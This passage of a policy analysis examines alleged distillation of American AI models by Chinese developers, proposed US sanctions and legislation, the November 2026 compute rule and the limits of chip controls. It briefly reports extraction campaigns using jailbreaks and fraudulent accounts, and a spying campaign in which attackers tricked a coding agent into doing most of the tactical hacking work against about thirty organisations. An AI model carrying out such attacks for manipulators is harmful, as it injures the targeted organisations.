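Critics of the order have the better reading of the existing rules. Discussing Alibaba's alleged distillation campaign, Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at Commerce, told Osmonbekov that "querying it through an API is not exporting the model". The Entity List restricts exports, so if an answer isn't an export, adding a Chinese developer to the list would not by itself make it illegal for an American company to answer that developer's prompts.

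### From a memo to talk of sanctions

The White House began acting on distillation on 23 April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, director of its science office, sent federal agencies a memorandum, NSTM-4. He wrote that the government had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" against American models by foreign entities based mainly in China. These campaigns used proxy accounts and jailbreaks. Kratsios also objected to developers calling the resulting models open.

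Kratsios committed the administration to sharing intelligence with American developers, helping them coordinate and working with them on better defences. He also promised to "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. But The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI* notes that he accepted legitimate distillation as part of the industry and did not name any Chinese model. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), from IAPS, a research institute that favours stronger action, argues that the memo should also have addressed distillers' access to advanced chips and specified which penalties the government would use.

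The next day the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. China's embassy in Washington said it opposed "the unjustified suppression of Chinese companies" (Michigan Public, 2026).

The threats became more specific after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration supported open-source models but could sanction companies that stole from American developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). Within two days, he wrote on X that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounts to theft of intellectual property.

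According to MeriTalk, Bessent also claimed that the government was finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones. A real watermark would be much stronger evidence than any made public against DeepSeek or Moonshot. He may have been using the word loosely, perhaps to mean that some Chinese models call themselves Claude.

Commerce officials raised the subject with Chinese regulators the same month, at the Chengdu talks described earlier. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether distillation counts as theft, a question American law doesn't clearly settle.

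### What the main House bill would do

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) on 15 April, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later by 43 votes to 0. The bill would punish "model extraction attacks", which it defines as taking a closed American model's capabilities without authorisation to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. The querying must also meet at least one of three conditions:

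- It gets around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions.
- It uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials.
- It breaks terms that specifically forbid using the model's outputs to build another one.

The definition has no minimum size, so it could cover both the Shanghai Jiao Tong University project that used about 5,000 answers from o1 and Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges with Claude. Center for Data Innovation (2026), a Washington think tank that otherwise likes the bill, considers the definition too broad because it relies so heavily on terms of service. Developers write those terms, so a company that changed its terms could also change what the US government may punish.

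Officials could infer a user's purpose from the volume and timing of requests, the use of coordinated accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule. The bill defines an "entity of concern" to include companies based in China or Russia and, apparently, any other foreign person who carries out an extraction attack. The definition would not cover an American company that distilled Claude with fake accounts.

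Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the government would have to identify the companies responsible for distillation attacks and the foreign businesses that knowingly supply them with accounts. It would then publish a list of attackers. An interagency committee would vote on additions to the Entity List, and the president could block the property of those identified and prohibit transactions with them. As introduced, the bill appears to require a vote only for attacks identified after the first assessment, so the 2025 and 2026 campaigns alone might not trigger one. The president's sanctions power would also cover earlier cases.

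FDD Action (2026) supports the bill, arguing that China gets around chip controls by distilling closed American models instead of training its own. This overstates what distillation replaces, since DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot all had to pretrain their models. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) makes a better argument, that the required assessment would create a public record of each company's methods and of how much distillation contributed to its models. It acknowledges that public evidence doesn't yet show this for any laboratory.

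In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, his testimony to the House China committee, Mahmood (2026) argued that distillation would naturally keep Chinese models a few months behind, and that independent innovation would be very unlikely to produce so steady a gap. But the gap on Epoch's index shrank sharply up to January 2025 and then widened again. Developers who read the same papers and copy each other's published designs could also stay a few months apart without distilling anything. Mahmood himself says the effect of distillation is hard to estimate.

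### The threat of retaliation

In a statement translated by CSET, China's Commerce Ministry promised on 27 July to take "all measures necessary" against American actions that substantially harmed China's interests, but didn't specify any. The ministry also pointed to divisions in the United States, noting that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models.

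Retaliation had a recent precedent. The Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent to its list of Chinese military companies in June. China then placed export controls and government procurement restrictions on selected American companies, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026). China also dominates the supply of the rare earth minerals that American defence, car and chip companies need.

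The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026) reports that an interagency committee approved DeepSeek for the Entity List in 2025, but that the administration held off to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. More than 100 other companies had also been approved but not listed. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) found no additions between October 2025 and the end of June 2026.

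This weakens one argument for the House bill. Just Security says that leaving sanctions to the president's discretion gives Washington leverage, since he can withhold them if a company stops distilling. But Chinese companies have little reason to stop if they expect him to withhold sanctions anyway. Mandatory sanctions would be a more credible threat, but the president could no longer offer to spare companies that stop.

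### What had become law by December 2026

None of the proposed penalties for distillation had become law by early December. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported in mid-October that the government had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation. On 23 November Commerce added seven Southeast Asian companies to the list in a case concerning hardware rather than distillation. They included Megaspeed, a data centre operator accused of helping China obtain restricted chips.

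| Measure | Main effect | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House memo NSTM-4 (April) | Agencies share information and consider penalties | Issued, with no penalties of its own |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (April) | Public list of attackers, possible sanctions | Approved by a House committee, not law |
| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act (July) | Developers can share more information about attacks | Introduced, not law |
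| AI Cyber Defense Act (October) | A standards agency defines distillation attacks and sets voluntary standards | Referred to committee, not law |
| Treasury sanctions or Entity List designation | Blocked transactions or restricted exports | Threatened, with none reported over distillation |

Developers can already exchange some information through the Frontier Model Forum, but Bloomberg reported in April that they shared little about distillation because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed. The July bill responds to this problem. *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, from Rep. George Whitesides' office, presents it as a way for developers to coordinate their responses. This proposal depends the least on proving who trained what, because companies can share warning signs before they know which laboratory is behind them.

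Supporters had hoped to attach the model theft bill to the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists four bills whose provisions lawmakers were trying to add. All four concern chips or chipmaking equipment, and the model theft bill isn't among them. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again. The committee's unanimous vote suggests that the model theft bill could survive the change to Democratic control.

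Analysts quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) attribute the current pressure on Chinese developers to American companies' own defences and the new limits on overseas computing power, not to sanctions.

### Why existing law fits distillation badly

Under contract law, a developer can generally sue distillers for breaking its terms of use only if they agreed to those terms. A Chinese laboratory that used accounts opened by a reseller, or bought logs of other people's conversations from one, may never have done so. Even if it did, the developer would have to prove its losses and collect damages, possibly from a company with few assets in the United States.

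Trade secret law covers valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It works well against people who steal files. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade secret theft for taking more than 2,000 pages about the company's AI technology. An answer that Claude gives to a customer isn't secret in the same way, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act expressly permits reverse engineering.

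Developers still have an argument, because the act treats misrepresentation as an improper way to acquire a secret. Using fake accounts is a form of misrepresentation, and hidden reasoning traces are easier to call secret than visible answers. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website could amount to taking the secret database behind them, even though anyone could request a single quote. A court might reason the same way about millions of model answers, but Compulife's quotes came directly from its database, whereas a model's answers do not reveal its weights.

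IAPS wants Congress to remove the uncertainty by declaring that companies identified under the House bill have taken part in significant trade secret theft. The declaration would help the government use existing sanctions under a 2022 intellectual property law. It would also let officials treat a breach of terms as theft without a court deciding whether the developer had lost a secret.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer system without permission or exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone does not exceed authorised access merely by misusing information they were entitled to obtain. A paying customer who trains a model on Claude's answers therefore probably doesn't violate the act, but a company that returns under false names after being banned may. The Center for Data Innovation considers neither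 this act nor trade secret law likely to be enough against coordinated, state-affiliated extraction.

Copyright offers developers even less. American copyright requires a human author, and the US Copyright Office holds that text generated entirely by a model has none. If a person has substantially shaped or edited an answer, some of it may qualify, but any rights would usually belong to the customer under OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms. Copyright also doesn't protect a method of solving a problem, which is often what a student model learns.

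### Objections to punishing distillation

American developers trained their own models on huge amounts of other people's work, often without permission. In 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic's training on lawfully acquired books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle the case. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*, calls the question of who owns the data in AI systems "fraught".

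If learning from someone else's text is acceptable, it is hard to call learning from Claude's text theft in itself. The usual reply is that distillers deceive the developer with fake accounts and use the answers to build a direct competitor. The point about deception is good, but it supports a narrower law than the one the House committee approved. Congress could punish large-scale fraud to obtain access and leave ordinary breaches of terms to the companies.

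A narrower law would also help with the unclear line between using a model and distilling it. A software company might use Claude to write code for a year and later fine-tune a small model on its own archive, which includes Claude's work. That company could also show the bill's signs of distillation, such as heavy use that coincides with the development of another model. Supporters of the bill can reply that a network of 25,000 fraudulent accounts is not a borderline case, and that officials don't have to sanction every breach. The AI Cyber Defense Act would have the standards agency NIST work with industry to define distillation attacks, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. The House bill would define them for sanctions purposes without waiting for that work.

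Sanctions also cannot recall published weights, and penalties aimed at one company don't easily reach others that learn from its models. American firms that built products on a sanctioned company's model might have to check whether they could still use it. Just Security acknowledges this disruption and suggests general licences and transition periods to limit it.

Supporters of sanctions want to influence future models, not undo existing ones. How much sanctions could do this depends on the company. By May, Commerce had approved 75,000 advanced chips for Alibaba, but none had shipped. Alibaba could lose that supply if it were added to the Entity List, since Commerce would probably refuse further licences. A developer that gets no chips from the United States would have less to lose. Blocking sanctions go further, prohibiting most dealings with a company, including payments and hosting. But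 they would also disrupt more American businesses and give Beijing more reason to retaliate.

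## The November 2026 rule on overseas computing power

Sanctions for distillation were still only a threat, but other American measures were already making Chinese developers' work harder. Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their defences over the summer and autumn, and on 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted the computing power that Chinese companies can rent abroad. Because these changes came within weeks of each other, Chinese developers' releases over the next year are the closest thing to a test of how much each one matters.

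### Which data centres need a licence

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips while Chinese companies could still rent them there. BIS (2026) says its new rule ensures that existing restrictions "cannot be circumvented through remote computing arrangements".

A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). The rule applies wherever the data centre is located. A foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The rule also covers companies from Macau and from other countries under US arms embargoes.

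A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 750 H100s, the figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Newer chips have a higher TPP, so it takes fewer of them to reach the threshold.

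BIS anticipated several ways around the limit. The limit still applies when a company rents through an intermediary or hires a company elsewhere to train the model, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If a data centre operator won't say who its customers are, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. An operator that starts serving Chinese companies only after the chips arrive must get a licence itself.

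Splitting the work between sites fails too if the sites are "linked". AnJie Broad's *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), a guide from a Chinese law firm, explains that two data centres are linked only if they have a network connection and can share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. Common ownership alone isn't enough. AnJie Broad also finds it unclear whether the threshold applies to each Chinese customer separately or to all of a data centre's Chinese customers combined. If combined, two customers with 400 H100s each would exceed it.

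Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. According to VOA, BIS gave the deadline as 17 February 2027 in guidance published on 1 December and said it would review applications case by case. Operators must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it.

New shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence whatever the amount, unless the recipient belongs to an American company. This could reduce new capacity for Chinese customers even where an existing data centre gets permission to continue.

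The rule's legal basis is uncertain because BIS had backed the pending bill to give it power over remote access, as WilmerHale notes. According to *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, BIS now maintains that its October 2023 rule already prohibited these services. Some operators may therefore drop Chinese customers early, because applying for a licence would draw attention to their past business.

The same rule formally removes the AI Diffusion Rule's unenforced control on model weights (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). BIS has therefore extended its control over the use of chips while dropping one on the models trained on them.

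### What a developer can train below the threshold

A company that rents 750 H100s can still do a lot. At the working rate used earlier, the chips would together perform 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. The table applies that speed to the earlier estimates, assuming 5,000 tokens per exchange with Claude.

| Work | Compute | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Kimi K3 on all 23 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot | 7.2 × 10²² FLOP | 3 days |
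| Turning DeepSeek-V3-Base into R1 | 147,000 chip-hours | 8 days |
| Pretraining DeepSeek-V3-Base | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4 months |
| Pretraining Kimi K3 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 22 months |

The rule therefore allows plenty of computing power for fine-tuning on another model's answers, and even for repeating what DeepSeek did in 2024. But a developer can't pretrain a model like K3 on this much rented hardware before competitors have moved on to newer models.

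A developer also can't easily combine several small rentals for pretraining. The chips have to exchange partial results constantly, so the sites would need the kind of connection that makes BIS count them together. RL is easier to divide, because each site can generate attempts on its own and send back the text. Whether BIS would treat those sites as linked could matter a good deal to developers that now use much of their compute for RL.

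### Delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

On 26 November Reuters reported that both American measures threatened Chinese developers' schedules. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the version published in The Business Times, cites two people familiar with the matter who said Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but had fallen behind. One of them attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Z.ai had then hoped to finish training the model, which has about 3 trillion weights, and release it by the end of the year, but the same person said the new computing rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

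Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. K3 came out in July 2026, so its successor, Kimi K4, would normally follow in about January 2027. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) puts the delayed release at around mid-2027.

Moonshot has already given up some future capacity. In the week BIS announced the rule, it withdrew from a contract to rent Nvidia B300 chips in Indonesia, according to two people with direct knowledge cited in The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026) reports that Moonshot had agreed to pay about half the price upfront, rather than the more typical 15%. Agreeing to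 such a large upfront payment suggests that it badly wanted the chips.

A B300 cost $7.72 an hour to rent at the end of October, according to an index cited by The Business Times, so the contract's $150 million would buy about 19 million chip-hours. By the earlier estimate, pretraining K3 took about 12 million H100-hours, and the B300 is much faster, so the contract could have covered the pretraining of a considerably larger model. But the chips were not due to start operating until 2027 at the earliest, so losing them couldn't have delayed anything in 2026.

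Moonshot has started distilling Google and Meta models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's have become harder to copy, according to a person familiar with the company. This fits OpenAI's argument that distillers move to the least protected provider. Moonshot is also seeking computing capacity in Europe, but the threshold applies there too, so a European data centre would still need a licence to rent it enough chips for a flagship model.

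### Why the two measures should affect different models

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution and is quoted by VOA, expects defences against distillation to matter sooner than limits on remote computing. This is because the defences affect the post-training of "intermediary model releases", the updates between flagship models. He expects the limits on remote computing to have a major impact on the large pretraining runs behind the flagships.

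The table above supports this division, since fine-tuning fits easily below the licence threshold and pretraining a flagship model doesn't. Developers can postpone the effect of a chip shortage by improving a base model they have already pretrained, but not indefinitely if American models keep getting better.

Z.ai's releases fit Chan's claim less well. Its flagship was delayed, but the stronger defences didn't stop it from releasing GLM-5.4, an interim model, on 23 November. Chan can still be right, since a flagship also needs post-training, and GLM-5.4 might have been better or come out sooner if Z.ai had been able to extract more reasoning from American models.

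Z.ai built GLM-5.4 on an existing model with 750 billion weights and says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. Outside tests have not yet confirmed this. If they do, better engineering can make up for a good deal of missing compute. The comparison is also vague, because models of the same size can differ greatly in performance.

### How far Huawei chips can replace rented Nvidia chips

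Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that the effect will vary between developers. Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centres with advanced Nvidia chips. Other developers train on both Nvidia and Chinese hardware, and Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems around its Ascend chips. Constantin reports that Z.ai has also partly opened its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips.

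Companies that switch chips also have to adapt their software. DeepSeek is rewriting software made for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, to run on Huawei's equivalent, CANN, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Its engineers have to make sure the calculations still run quickly and give the right results.

Triolo says China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough computing capacity for training. He calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at a competitive level. Reliability matters because one failure can interrupt the whole run. If each chip failed on average once every 50,000 hours (an invented figure), a run on 10,000 chips would have a failure about every five hours. A developer that used 30,000 chips to make up for their slower speed would have a failure about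 every 100 minutes. After each failure, the system must return to the last saved copy of the weights and repeat the lost work.

Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, although switching to domestic hardware could eventually make Chinese developers less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. He thinks the measure to watch is how well models trained entirely on Chinese chips perform. Those results would also show whether Z.ai depends on overseas computing as claimed. A company with its own supply of Chinese chips should be less exposed to the rule than Moonshot, yet Reuters' source blames the rule for a possible further delay to GLM-5.5. Either Z.ai still needs rented Nvidia chips for its largest model, or the rule is an excuse for the delay.

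### How much the delays prove so far

The rule probably hasn't caused much of GLM-5.5's delay so far. Z.ai had planned to release the model in November, but the rule took effect only on the 19th, and data centres already serving Chinese companies have until February to get a licence. Operators that saw the rule coming could have turned customers away earlier, though nobody has reported that this happened to Z.ai.

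That leaves the defences against distillation as a possible cause of the delay, but training may also have overrun for ordinary reasons. GLM-5.5 has about four times as many weights as the base of GLM-5.4, and training a much larger model can easily take longer than planned. Reuters' source also blamed the defences for only part of the delay.

The sources who described these delays are anonymous, and people close to a late project have a reason to blame Washington. They may also want to influence BIS, which is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. American companies and officials, too, would like to believe that their measures work. But the claim that a lack of distilled data slows development is somewhat more credible, because admitting this is embarrassing for Chinese companies, especially Moonshot, which denies that K3's gains came from distillation.

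DeepSeek's researchers reportedly calculated in October that losing distillation entirely would by itself widen their lag behind the leading American models from between three and six months to nine months, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Moonshot's forecast for computing power implies a similar setback, because releasing a flagship every twelve months instead of every six raises the average age of a company's newest flagship from three months to six. This adds three months to the average lag, even if each new flagship is as close to the American frontier on release day as before. Both figures are companies' own guesses about a complete cutoff, which neither measure has achieved.

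Prices provide some evidence that doesn't depend on anonymous sources. By 24 November the B300's hourly price had fallen 7%, to $7.19, as Asian data centres looked for American customers to replace Chinese ones. A loss of Chinese demand would cause such a fall, but a few weeks of prices can't rule out other causes. The fall also doesn't show how well Chinese developers can train without those chips.

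### What would separate the causes

Comparing progress before and after the 17 February deadline can help identify the cause of a slowdown. If interim models improve more slowly before the deadline, defences against distillation are the more likely cause. If interim models keep improving but new, larger base models arrive late, a shortage of computing power is more plausible.

Developers' different exposure to the rule allows a second comparison. Anthropic accuses Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek of distilling Claude, so better defences should slow all four to some extent. Losing overseas data centres should hurt Moonshot and Alibaba most. For release intervals, the calculation would be

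$$\text{effect of the rule} \approx \Delta_{\text{Moonshot, Alibaba}} - \Delta_{\text{Z.ai, DeepSeek}}$$

where Δ is the average change in the interval after February. With only four companies, one failed training run could distort the answer. The comparison would also give too low a figure if the rule slowed Z.ai and DeepSeek as well, and it would be misleading if the four had found very different ways around the defences.

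BIS's licensing decisions would help show whether lost computing power had delayed K4. If BIS let a data centre keep serving Moonshot at full capacity and K4 was still late, lost computing power would be a poor explanation. If BIS refused the licences and K4 still arrived on time, Moonshot would have found chips elsewhere or needed fewer than it claimed.

The models themselves would provide the best evidence. If Moonshot published K4's number of active weights and training tokens, outsiders could estimate its pretraining compute with the 6ND rule and compare it with K3's. If Moonshot also released the base model, they could test K4 as it was before post-training. A base model no better than K3's would suggest that pretraining had held K4 back. If the base model was much better but the finished K4 had disappointing results in coding and tool use, that would point to post-training, where the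 loss of Claude's reasoning should matter most.

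## What chip controls can and cannot stop

Chinese developers' next flagship models should show how badly they need rented chips. The cases described so far already show what passed between the two industries and, for some, how much computing the transfer replaced. In the table, the chip-hours for pretraining V3 and for R1 are DeepSeek's own figures, and the rest are estimates at the working rate used earlier.

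| Case | What crossed | Stage | What it saved | Chips still needed | Could anyone stop or recall it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's six small models | R1's reasoning, with permission | Post-training | A long RL search for good methods | 2.4 million chip-hours to pretrain the 32B base | No, DeepSeek published the weights |
| OpenAI's models and DeepSeek (alleged) | Answers, grades, perhaps hidden reasoning | Post-training | At most R1's 147,000 chip-hours, plus failed experiments | 2.7 million chip-hours to pretrain V3 | OpenAI could close accounts but not retrieve answers |
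| Campaigns against Claude (alleged) | Reasoning, coding sessions, grades, tasks | Post-training | Not measured | All pretraining, and the student's own RL attempts | Partly, with bans and hidden reasoning |
| Training of Kimi K3 (alleged) | Answers from Claude Fable 5 | Late post-training | Not measured | 12 million chip-hours of pretraining | Partly, before Moonshot had the answers |
| Release of Kimi K3 | Weights | Finished model | All of K3's training | At least 64 chips to run it as Moonshot recommends | No |
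| ChatBIT | Llama's weights | Pretrained model | 110,000 chip-hours, if the base was Llama 2 | One chip for a few hours, then enough to run it | No |
| Inkling | Answers from Kimi K2.5 | Start of post-training | Not measured | 7.7 million chip-hours of pretraining | No, and the licence apparently allowed it |
| Foreign use of Claude Fable 5 | Answers to ordinary requests | Use of a finished model | Training and running a comparable model | None of the customer's own | Yes, but the June order cut off Americans too |
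| Data centres abroad | Use of Nvidia chips | Every stage | Importing the chips | As many as at home | Yes, by refusing licences under the November rule |

DeepSeek's small models and ChatBIT could be built without new pretraining only because Alibaba and Meta had published the base models. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Thinking Machines all pretrained their large models themselves, even if they later trained those models on answers from another developer's model.

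The entries in the last column depend mostly on whether the recipient has a copy or uses a service. A developer can close an API account and a government can refuse a licence for a rented cluster, but neither can take back a file or answers that someone has already saved. Chip controls therefore work best against a company that needs a continuing supply of computing power.

### The argument that chip controls are futile

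To work, a chip control has to hold back every capable developer, because a single published model gives its capabilities to everyone who downloads it. Developers also need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability. On this view, the controls delay the spread of capabilities by a few months at most, at a high cost to American chip companies.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, gives technical support for this position, although her narrower target is rules that single out a model for scrutiny once its training passes a fixed number of operations. On one public leaderboard, the average score of the best models with up to 13 billion weights rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Hooker attributes this gain to better data, distillation from larger models and other techniques that add little to the compute a regulator would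 count.

Her most striking examples compare models by their number of weights rather than by training operations. Meta's Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B with 4% as many weights. But Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 3.5 trillion for Falcon, so by the 6ND rule it took about a fifth as much compute. That is still a large improvement, but far less than the sizes suggest. Many strong small models also learned from larger ones, which somebody had to train first.

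Gupta and Reddie add military examples. Ukrainian forces use models with only millions of weights, on Nvidia hardware about one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200. Zhousidun, a Chinese-made data set, is designed to train models to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. No plausible limit on data-centre chips would prevent work like this. If the aim of chip controls is to keep AI out of China's weapons, these examples are close to decisive evidence that the controls cannot achieve it.

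They are weak evidence against using the controls to slow the development of leading general models, which take vastly more compute. Gupta and Reddie also point out that Tencent's Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek's R1 were trained on chips that complied with the export rules. But the 2022 limits allowed DeepSeek's H800 chips, and Washington banned them a year later. This shows that officials set the limits badly, not that no limit could have worked. Gupta and Reddie, who don't claim that compute is irrelevant, want officials to test what models can do on given hardware and to change the chip thresholds when a dangerous application turns out to need less compute than expected.

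### The argument that distillation makes chips more important

Anthropic wrote in a February 2026 post that distillation undermines chip controls but also strengthens the case for them. Both claims can be true. If every developer can cheaply collect good post-training data, the remaining differences between their models will come mostly from pretraining, further RL and the ability to serve users, all of which require chips.

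Suppose a model takes 100 units of compute, 90 for pretraining and 10 for post-training, and distillation cuts post-training to 1 unit. The developer still needs 91 units, 99% of them for pretraining. A rival with only 60 units can't build the model, however many of Claude's answers it collects. Kyle Chan, quoted by VOA, similarly expects limits on remote computing to mainly hurt large pretraining runs.

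If pretraining and post-training instead take 50 units of compute each, distillation that removes nine-tenths of the post-training compute brings the total down to 55, and the rival with 60 units can build the model. Anthropic's argument therefore gets weaker as developers put more of their compute into RL, unless the student model has to learn the new skills through its own practice.

The argument also doesn't apply to people who download a finished model. Someone who wants to use K3 for hacking needs only enough chips to run it. Chips matter most to a company that wants to lead or serve millions of customers, and much less to a user who is content with a model a few months behind.

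### Access and performance effects

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how capabilities can spread quickly while the developers with the most compute stay ahead. They describe a model's performance p as a function of the money i that its developer spends on training compute:

$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

The function f_h gives the number of operations that the money buys, which rises as hardware gets cheaper. The function f_a gives the performance that those operations produce, which rises as algorithms improve. Together, cheaper hardware and better algorithms cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

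Greater efficiency has an access effect, because more developers can afford a given level of performance, and a performance effect, because each developer can get more from the same budget. Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute, a follower has 10, and a new capability requires 300. If efficiency triples every year and neither buys more chips, the leader reaches the capability after one year and the follower after about three. By then the leader can do what would originally have taken about 3,000 units, so it still has ten times as much effective compute as the follower and has probably found other capabilities.

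A tenfold lead in compute doesn't always make a model much more useful. Software has recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra compute barely helps and followers catch up. In open-ended work such as finding software flaws, the leader can keep gaining. Pilz and colleagues also expect leaders to extend their lead by spending more and keeping their algorithms secret.

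The basic model behind the performance effect assumes that developers have only the AI models they train themselves. An extension covers access through APIs, published weights and theft. When Moonshot published K3's weights, users with far too little compute to train it got its capabilities immediately, without waiting for training to become more efficient. The performance effect still favours whoever can train K3's successor.

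### How long a compute deficit should delay a follower

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how much delay chip controls should cause. Suppose the follower has the same algorithms as the leader but only 1/D as much compute, and both increase their compute at the same rate. If compute grows by a factor of $g_c$ each year and efficiency by a factor of $g_e$, the follower's lag in months is

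$$L = 12 \times \frac{\ln D}{\ln(g_c \times g_e)}$$

For illustration, let compute grow fivefold a year and efficiency threefold. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, and a tenfold deficit causes a delay of

$$L = 12 \times \frac{\ln 10}{\ln 15} \approx 10\ \text{months}$$

The formula also works in reverse. A lag of four months, the shortest of the estimates for open-weight models, implies a deficit of

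$$D = 15^{4/12} \approx 2.5$$

A lag of eight months, the longest of the general estimates, implies a deficit of about 6.

When progress is rapid, even a large shortage of chips can cause only a short delay. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute may be only ten months behind, though the lag would be more than 15 months if compute only tripled each year and efficiency doubled. A short lag is therefore poor evidence that chip controls have failed.

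### Why distillation can't take all the credit

If Chinese developers had a tenth of the leaders' compute and were only four months behind, something besides compute would have made up a factor of about four. Distillation could explain part of that, but the calculation leaves out several other things.

Much of the gap may come from measurement. Private tests put some Chinese models further behind than public tests do, and American companies may have better models they haven't released. If the true lag were eight months, only a factor of about 1.6 would need explaining.

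The tenfold figure may also be wrong for the largest training runs. A country's total stock of chips is a poor guide to the size of its largest run, because a company can concentrate its chips on one model. American developers use many of theirs to serve customers and run experiments. Moonshot and Alibaba have also rented Nvidia chips abroad, which a count of chips inside China would not include.

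Followers can also save compute by using published designs, engineering better, and skipping experiments that the leaders have already shown to be useless. But American developers' secret algorithms should make the lag longer than the formula suggests, so distillation and other factors would have to account for a larger difference between the expected and actual lag.

DeepSeek's researchers reportedly calculated that losing distillation would add three to six months to their lag. At the growth rates used here, that equals having half to a quarter of the compute. The upper figure could account for the whole factor of four only if the other explanations contributed nothing. Both figures also rest on one company's guess about itself. Distillation probably shortens the lag by some months, but nobody can tell how many from the size of the gap.

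### Controlling access to models as well

A lead in compute is worth less if rivals can copy the models it produces. This is the best reason to control access to models as well as chips, by securing the weights, checking customers, hiding the models' reasoning and perhaps requiring export licences. Access controls, unlike chip controls, can affect post-training, where distillation helps most.

The developer of a closed model can also see misuse. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers tricked Anthropic's coding agent into doing an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work against about thirty organisations. Anthropic's access rules did not keep the group out, but the company could observe and disrupt the campaign. If the attackers had used a downloaded model, no developer would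 have seen their requests.

Refusing someone a closed model withholds its capabilities only until a similar open model appears. If the best open model is four months behind, the delay is about four months. That may be worthwhile for a model that can find serious software flaws, but it is a poor reason to block ordinary foreign customers from a writing assistant.

Broad restrictions can also defeat their own purpose. The June 2026 order gave allied countries a reason to build on open-weight models, and the strongest of these are now Chinese. Narrow limits on dangerous uses and on large-scale distillation would avoid much of this problem.

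### Adapting to capabilities that have spread

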